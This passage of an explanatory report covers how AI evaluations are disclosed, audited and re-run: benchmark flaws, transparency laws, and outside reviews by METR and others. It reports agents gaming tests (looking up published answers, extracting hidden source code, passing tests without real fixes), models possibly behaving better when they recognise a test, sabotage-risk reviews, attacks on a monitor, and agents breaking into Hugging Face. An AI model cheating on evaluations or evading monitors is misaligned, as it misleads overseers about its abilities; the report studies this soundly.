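| Results for subgroups of the test | 0% (17%) | 63% (89%) | 43% (43%) |
| Harness and budget | 0% (100%) | 21% (95%) | 14% (71%) |
| Controls on test questions in the training data | 0% (0%) | 11% (37%) | 0% (14%) |
| Controls on source material in the training data | 0% (0%) | 0% (21%) | 0% (0%) |
| Controls on outcomes known before training ended | 0% (17%) | 16% (16%) | 0% (14%) |
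| Controls on familiar question patterns | 0% (0%) | 16% (21%) | 0% (0%) |
| Controls on finding answers during the test | 0% (44%) | 0% (40%) | 14% (29%) |
| Whether others can generate fresh questions | 0% (0%) | 21% (95%) | 0% (14%) |

Five of the rows are about contamination, which Angulo and colleagues define more broadly than usual. A held-out test set deals with only one kind, test questions in the training data. If someone writes a private medical quiz from published case reports, for example, the model may still have been trained on the reports. An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test, so the evaluator has to record the controls for each run.

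All 12 system cards mentioned the harness or budget, but on average they gave only one of the five details the coders looked for. The researchers had predicted that system cards would do better than benchmark papers on this point, but the cards did worse.

The comparison is a little unfair to system cards, because a card may cover dozens of tests while a benchmark paper describes one at length. The coders also had to use the first score even if the developer had documented a later one better, so a company that opened with a coding score would get no credit for describing its bioweapons tests carefully.

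Agreement between the coders was low. The researchers measured it with kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two coders each mark a field absent in 90 of 100 documents. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the documents. If they agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. The study's median kappa across the eight fields was 0.21, using a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. Some of the low values arise because a few fields were almost always absent, which makes chance agreement high. But agreement on subgroup results and on answers found during the test was poor even by a measure that allows for this.

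Much of the coders' disagreement was about how much detail counts as complete. On 11 documents, only one of the two coders accepted the harness description, and a study author then ruled all 11 incomplete. A more lenient rule would have raised the figures for harness and budget. The finding that developers leave out a lot is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. System cards were the easiest documents to code, with 75% raw agreement.

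### Broader transparency scores

Other surveys cover far more than evaluations, and their overall scores can be misleading about test quality. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, but only about nine concern evaluations, while the rest cover matters such as training data, water use and whistleblower protection. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had rewritten the indicators and added low-scoring companies, so the fall doesn't measure how much companies changed. Some companies did withdraw information, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

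Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish their evaluation results but often omit details outsiders would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

xAI got 14 out of 100 in that index. In the same month, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, put it among the best companies, at about 80%. Their system searches public sources and has three language models vote on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent. It gives nearly half the weight to safety topics, on which xAI had published more. An official who cites a company's "transparency score" therefore needs to check what the score counts.

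The automated method costs under $3 for 50 models, but majority voting can't fix a mistake that all three language models make. The paper also reports 23 scored items, but its table lists 36. The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

Automation may be most useful for tracking gaps over time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and flags problems such as missing documentation and scores that aren't comparable.

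*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental costs. Outsiders' work was broader and more rigorous. Some of the difference in rigour is probably due to selection, because the study required peer review for outside papers but not for developers' reports.

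Disclosures by developers of open-weight models have similar gaps. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), these developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without specifying how they tested the model or when its safeguards fail.

### What was reported and what was true

Surveys of this kind can establish what a developer wrote, but not whether it was true, whether the test was any good, or whether the developer did nothing about a topic it left out. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) covers the public documents for 14 image and video generators. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material, and several popular systems had no card. According to the paper, missing documentation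 doesn't prove that a developer has no safeguards.

A developer can also fill in a field incorrectly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, one section gave a limit of 1 million tokens. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. A coder who read the first version would have given credit for a stated budget, even though it was wrong. The correction also makes any failure on that test stronger evidence of inability.

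The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections with dates. One changed a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models", to match the wording in an earlier card. The second change matters more, because anyone quoting the original wording would have credited Anthropic with a broader promise than it had made.

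Deliberate deception would be harder to catch. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A reporting checklist would probably not have exposed this, because a company willing to rig a test could also give false answers on the checklist. Someone has to repeat the test or inspect the original records to find such deception.

### Tracing one safety conclusion

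In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic bases part of its safety case on its earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. It had judged that model to pose "very low alignment risk", where alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. It also cites its observations of Opus 5's covert capabilities, or ability to act without being noticed.

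| Step in the argument | Type of support | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 | Test results, plus a judgement about how to weigh them | Run public benchmarks on both models |
| Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk | An earlier judgement by Anthropic | Read the earlier assessment and test Fable 5 |
| Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties | Test results, plus a judgement about what is concerning | Look for counterexamples in the released model |
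| Its observed covert capabilities support the conclusion | Test results that depend heavily on elicitation | Repeat the tests, given the tasks, the harness and suitable access |

The first step is the easiest to check because customers can use both models. But an "overall" comparison depends on how the results are weighted, as does CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 5 could be weaker than Fable 5 on average and still be better at the skills that would make a misaligned model dangerous, so readers need separate results on those skills.

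The second step carries over any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5. Anthropic used a similar comparison in May, when it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. Comparisons like these save a lot of repeated work and are reasonable if the reference model was assessed thoroughly. But several reassuring system cards may then depend on the same judgement, so readers shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

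The third step is the hardest to verify, because testers can fail to find a problem that exists. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Fangcun suspected DeepSeek's model did. An outside finding on this step would add most if the evaluators had designed their own tests and could see the model's written reasoning. Evaluators who only reviewed Anthropic's write-up could judge its logic but would probably miss a behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

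A customer could check much of the capability comparison and could disprove the alignment claim by finding a bad enough example, but could not confirm that the risk is very low.

### Duties to publish and not to mislead

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have more duties.

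Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, lists the report's basic contents, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state whether third-party evaluators took part. A system card can fulfil these obligations. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year.

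Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to explain each redaction, as PolicyRisk notes. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and the California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests.

The law also bans false or misleading statements, including a large developer's claims about following its own framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover an honest mistake such as reporting the wrong token limit. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company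 with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

SB 53 makes it much harder for a large developer to release a frontier model without publishing any account of its risks. It is far less useful for checking an evaluation score, because a summary doesn't have to include the harness, the budget or the margin of error. A developer could leave most of the fields in Angulo and colleagues' survey blank and still comply. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice have to tell regulators more, but the public may still see only a summary.

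New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Attorney General will be able to sue developers that fail to file reports or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

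No federal law specifically requires developers to publish their evaluations. The general federal ban on deceptive business practices could apply to a false claim in a system card, but it doesn't require a company to publish a system card. The proposed American AI Security Act would give the government access to models, but the public wouldn't learn anything from that access alone.

### Why developers withhold details

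Security is a serious reason to withhold some material, since publishing a question about modifying a pathogen along with a good answer could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest redacting the dangerous parts but leaving enough for readers to judge the difficulty, as OpenAI did for a biology test in 2024. Developers also have good reason to keep most of a private test secret to avoid contamination, but publishing one example does little harm.

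Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the prompts and tools that get the best out of a model may be commercially valuable, but readers need them to judge whether a low score reflects the model or a weak test. Under STREAM, a developer can show these details to an independent body that vouches for them. This is better than disclosing nothing, but readers have to trust the body, and a report can get full credit for information they never see. The body's statement would be more useful if it specified what the body checked and whether it ran anything itself.

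Developers also write these reports on tight commercial schedules. STREAM provides a template to keep the burden low and finds that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. That is true for a single test, but a report covering 50 tests could have to address more than 1,000 points, even though some criteria wouldn't apply to every test. A data file published alongside the report would suit that amount of detail better than prose, and software could check it for gaps.

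Developers may omit some information because disclosing it is a low priority. Developers' staff told Reuel and colleagues that disclosures about social impacts get little attention unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement. Mamirov and colleagues add that the relevant facts are often scattered across teams and competing templates cover different things.

None of these reasons explains every omission. Disclosing the number of questions, the number of runs and the margin of error would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. The Gemini report left out expert scores that were already public, so the reason can't have been secrecy, though it might have been haste.

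Angulo and colleagues propose a form on which developers could enter "unknown" for any kind of contamination and explain whether that was because nobody could know, because they hadn't checked, or because they were keeping the answer confidential. Readers would no longer have to guess whether a blank meant secrecy or neglect, though a developer could still claim without evidence that it had controlled for contamination.

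## What re-runs and error audits have found

Outsiders can check a reported score by rerunning the evaluation or auditing its questions and scoring. In 2026, people who did this found serious errors in several well-known benchmarks. Some errors lowered every model's score, while others may have changed which model scored highest.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real fault in open-source software that a programmer has since fixed. The model gets a description of the fault and the unfixed code, and writes its own fix, which must pass all of a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping those that seemed sound.

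In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or flaws in the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

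| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests require a function name that the description never gives, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

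The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these tasks because models often failed them, and a flawed test is one reason for failing. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. Few of the other 362 tasks can have tests that reject correct fixes, because o3 usually passed them, so 16% is a reasonable estimate of the share of tasks with flaws that lower scores. The audit doesn't estimate how many tasks have tests that raise scores by accepting wrong fixes, because an audit of failures wouldn't find them.

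OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and 15 turns to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce them. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how much contamination raised the scores. One clue to its extent is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and linked it to roughly the right version of the software.

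OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro but had not yet audited the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter later flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

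These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Some broken tasks could still be passed. If none could, the maximum score would have been 73% by the agents' count or 66% by the engineers'. But the best score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so that model passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since they let incomplete fixes through. However, the agents listed weak tests as the main problem for only about 30 tasks and the engineers for about 69, so at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', were on tasks with overly strict tests or poor descriptions. The model may have guessed what those tests required from the surrounding code, or it may have found the original fix.

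### Errors in FrontierMath's problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The share was similar in the hardest tier, where 19 of the 50 problems were affected.

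Epoch had expected far fewer errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The later dataset was different, which may explain some of the difference in error rates. Reviewers could also easily have missed subtle mistakes, because a typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days. By 2026, models were good enough to help find such mistakes. Other benchmarks may also have more errors than their original reviewers found, particularly if few people can check the answers because the questions are so hard.

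After an audit corrected errors in FrontierMath, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This is consistent with errors in the answer key, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit when the key is wrong.

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery. Anyone could look for faults in SWE-bench Verified, but only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems are public, so very few people could notice a wrong answer. OpenAI was one of the few organisations that could have looked, because it funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions.

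### Agents that find the answer instead of solving the task

Some errors show up only in the transcript of a test. CAISI used a language model to search transcripts of its past tests for cheating, and people checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reports. The search covered Cybench, where it found that GPT-5 had looked up three answers, and two other benchmarks.

CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds the answer during a test and "grader gaming" when it gets past the scoring software with a shortcut.

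| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent did | Successful cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found a published solution online | GPT-5 in 3 cases, o3 in 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later version of the code | o3 on 2 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini on 5 tasks |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | 15 | Produced the required effect without using the intended software flaw | At least five models, on several tasks |

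Five tasks are 1% of SWE-benchVerified, so this cheating barely changed o4-mini's score. Cheating on a single task would affect a CVE-Bench score more, because the benchmark has so few tasks that each is worth nearly 7 points. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. In one part of the Cybench analysis, every model tried to guess at least one answer, but none of the guesses worked.

These counts are minimums, because CAISI's tool may have missed some cases. They also can't be used to rank the models by honesty, because CAISI ran some models more often than others.

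The way CAISI ran the tests was partly to blame. It gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, but this also let them look up later versions of the code. On Cybench, a configuration file that agents could read accidentally contained an answer. CAISI planned to change its set-up and to adopt a newer version of CVE-Bench whose developers had closed several loopholes. More generally, evaluators can restrict what an agent can reach, write scoring that checks for the intended solution, and read the transcripts.

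By mid-2026, looking up answers could raise a model's score substantially. Cursor, which has its own coding model, examined the successful attempts by Opus 4.8 (on its "Max" setting) on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% had retrieved the fix from the web or the project's history, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. When Cursor re-ran the test with the history sealed and internet access restricted, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

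The second run also helps interpret the 63%. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access to the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. If the model still passed the tasks it had originally solved without looking anything up, it could also solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix. The original score therefore overstated what Opus 4.8 could do, but treating every looked-up answer as evidence that it couldn't solve the task would have understated it.

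### Three time horizons for one model

METR had the same difficulty with a more influential measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of eight hours does not mean the model can work alone for eight hours, because the horizon measures task difficulty. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

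METR predicts the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t with the formula

σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the one in CAISI's item response model, with the logarithm of the human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task.

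In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
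|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each treatment has a drawback. The standard method measures success within the rules, but it underrates a model that cheated on tasks it could have done properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets a passing score, including by cheating. The two larger figures are also extrapolations, because METR's longest tasks take people less than 30 hours.

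The treatment also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. It would be far ahead of both at more than 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, including the "11.3 hours" that an official might quote as its finding. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the developer's own results.

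### A correction that METR published

Time horizons also depend on how METR fits the curve. Until 3 March 2026, its method used too strong a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation). This made every curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the estimated horizons of the most capable models.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, but there are few tasks long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%. That point then has to be estimated from the fitted curve. With a slope (β) of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. With a slope of 0.9, it reaches 50% at about 9.3 hours. A 10% flatter slope therefore raises the estimated horizon by 17%, with no change in the model's performance.

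METR (2026) explained the mistake in a post on 20 March, which gives the formula before and after the change and compares the results for every model. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can check much of the work. However, its public log of updates mentions a correction without giving its size or direction.

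This is a good example of a correction, particularly compared with the eight months that NIST and Bernstein spent disputing one number. METR also used the post to test some of its other choices. The effects on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, were larger than the mistake it had fixed:

| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
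| Treat every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the model's horizon is shorter even though it is given extra successes, because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks and those failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

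METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well had a large influence on the drop in the last row. The drop could also suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the tasks that account for most of the difference.

The adjustment for human task times is very uncertain, but it addresses a real problem. When METR (2026) released its current set of tasks in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Even so, most of the alternative estimates fall within METR's reported margin of error, which is often a factor of two in either direction. One of the main time-horizon researchers complained in an article published by METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the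 measurements are.

### The same model in two harnesses

A test can have sound questions and an honest model and still produce two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on hidden games for OpenAI's model in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

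| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for this purpose. The model did better with these features and no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without them. The best run with the features also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without them.

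ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests models through the same minimal interface so that they can be compared. The Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with its developer's own tools, which is closer to what an official needs to know about its possible use or misuse.

Problems arise when people compare scores from the two harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but more than a third below the maximum score.

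OpenAI had already re-run the older model because its low score was puzzling. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled score to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations. If the hidden-game score had also tripled, it would have risen from 7.8% to about 23%.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when re-run in its harness, compared with a published score of 30.16%. Strands is advertising its own product, and a result on the public games wouldn't be comparable with ARC Prize's result on the hidden ones. If the claim holds on the hidden games, Opus 5 would be level with Astra when each has a harness that suits it, instead of 32 points behind.

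### When a re-run disagrees with the developer

Outsiders sometimes confirm a developer's score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. When they get a different score, the cause is often hard to identify. In an early case, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch measured about 10% the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives two possible reasons: OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since then.

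OpenAI's and Epoch's results also differed less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's announcement had included a second score of 10% or less, as an Epoch staff member pointed out in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, and Epoch's result roughly matched it. The commenter didn't know how OpenAI had got the higher score, but suggested extra computing power, tools or a majority vote over many answers, and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

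Both parties also used problems that Epoch later corrected, so their scores could have been too low even if they matched. Cursor's re-run of SWE-bench Pro was more informative about the cause because Cursor changed the agent's access to existing fixes and measured the effect on the score.

### Errors in level and errors in ranking

How much an error misleads an official depends on the decision. FrontierMath's wrong answers lowered scores without changing the rankings much, so they would have mattered little to an official choosing between two suppliers. They would have mattered more to one deciding whether a model was capable enough to need extra safeguards, because the model would have looked less capable than it was.

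Contamination, cheating and the choice of harness usually affect some models more than others, so they are more likely to mislead officials who compare companies or countries. A flaw that seems to affect every model equally can also distort rankings if one model has seen the answers.

CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates this. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 Pro 74%, or about 405 and 370 tasks out of 500. Suppose that the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, which leaves 418 sound ones:

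| Assumption | GPT-5.5 on sound tasks | V4 Pro on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model passed any flawed task | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 passed 31 flawed tasks from memory and V4 Pro passed none | 89% | 89% |

In the first case, the American model's lead is real and the flawed tasks make it look slightly smaller. In the second, the lead almost disappears. The figure of 31 comes from the near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, and there is no evidence that GPT-5.5 also solved them or that V4 Pro hadn't seen them too. CAISI published only averages, which fit either case. The benchmark probably had about a tenth of the weight in CAISI's overall estimate, so the eight-month lag doesn't depend on it. Still, CAISI published the table about two months after OpenAI urged developers to stop reporting the benchmark.

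METR's curve-fitting mistake lengthened the estimated time horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest, which made progress look faster than it was. This could mislead a legislator deciding how soon new rules need to be in force, even if every model kept its place in the ranking.

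## Outside evaluators, auditors and results that cannot be published in full

Cursor could re-run SWE-bench Pro because the tasks are public and anyone can pay to use Opus 4.8. Outsiders who want to examine a private benchmark, an unreleased model or a company's internal safeguards first need someone to give them access, often the company whose claims they want to check.

### Four kinds of outside check

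People use "audit" and "independent evaluation" loosely. An outsider may do any of four things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Check | What the outsider does | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test by an independent evaluator | Runs its own tasks on the model or its safeguards | What the model did under stated conditions | Anything the tasks or the access didn't cover |
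| Review of the developer's evidence | Reads the developer's argument, data and internal documents | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Problems that the developer's own tests missed |
| Audit against a rule | Compares the developer's conduct with a law, a standard or its own policy | Whether the developer complied | Risks that the rule doesn't deal with |
| Accreditation of the testing laboratory | Examines the laboratory's staff, methods and records | Whether the laboratory is competent to run certain tests | Whether a particular result is right |

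Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 90% on a virology test. The model scores 85%, so the developer releases it without them. An auditor finds that the developer followed its policy. A reviewer questions why the threshold is 90% when human experts score 40%. An independent evaluator gives the model better tools and gets 93%. All three could be right, but an official who knew only about the audit would not know that the threshold may be too high or that the model can exceed it.

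The main international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. To accredit a laboratory, an outside body examines its staff, equipment, records and impartiality. It also checks that the laboratory validates its methods and can state the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation covers only a defined range of tests. Accredited laboratories test the same sample and compare results, much as the international network's members did with GSM8K.

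The parts of the standard on record-keeping and uncertainty would suit AI testing well, since every laboratory faces those problems. Validation is harder because evaluators have no reference model whose ability to carry out a cyberattack is known in advance, whereas a laboratory can test its scales with a certified mass. AI tests also change every few months, so an accreditation could soon be out of date.

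### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model would misuse its access to undermine people's work or control. METR (2026) published a review of the report on 12 March. METR was reviewing Anthropic's evidence, so its main task was to judge the argument.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the material under review, including five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) assessed how extensive the deletions were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and how much they mattered. This assessment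 is useful because readers of the public version can't check the deleted text themselves.

For an earlier pilot review, METR (2025) had access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, relying partly on the evidence it had seen for the sabotage review. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

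METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It was less satisfied with the supporting analysis, according to a machine-written summary on the news site PulseAugur. The two main concerns listed in the summary are that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it is being evaluated, which would weaken the alignment results, and that some misaligned behaviour might have escaped detection.

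Anthropic revised its report during the review and sent METR a new version on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the two versions and explained the differences. It also promised another update if changes in the final public version affected its opinions. Publishing both reviews was less tidy than reviewing only the final text, but it let readers know what the company had changed.

METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its work. This is in-kind support from companies under review, though it isn't a fee for a favourable opinion.

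METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a larger project, gives the clearest rules on who could edit METR's own text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR says it had more access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, which implies that developers had more say over some of those evaluations.

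A company that can veto the release of evidence still has considerable power. If the best evidence for a criticism is an internal incident log that the company won't release, METR can publish the criticism, but readers have to take it on trust.

METR also tests developers' safeguards directly. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment. METR's *Updates* page reports that they found new vulnerabilities.

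Outside reviews can also arrive late. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events up to 15 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review, but it had not done so when the commentator thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. An official who wanted an outside opinion on either section therefore had to wait more than three months after the cut-off date, long enough for a developer to release another model.

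### How independent are the evaluators?

Illinois and California have recently written independence rules for AI auditors. These rules don't apply to METR's existing work, but they are a reasonable standard for judging it.

Both states prohibit payment that depends on the result. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. California's SB 813 adds that the auditor should not depend on the company in its operations or management.

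METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard that last condition can be to meet. The work used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *In The News*. It also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits did not depend on METR's findings, so they would probably satisfy the rule on payment. But an evaluator that can't afford its analysis without the company's help depends on the company in practice, and a model may overlook faults that it shares with other models in its family.

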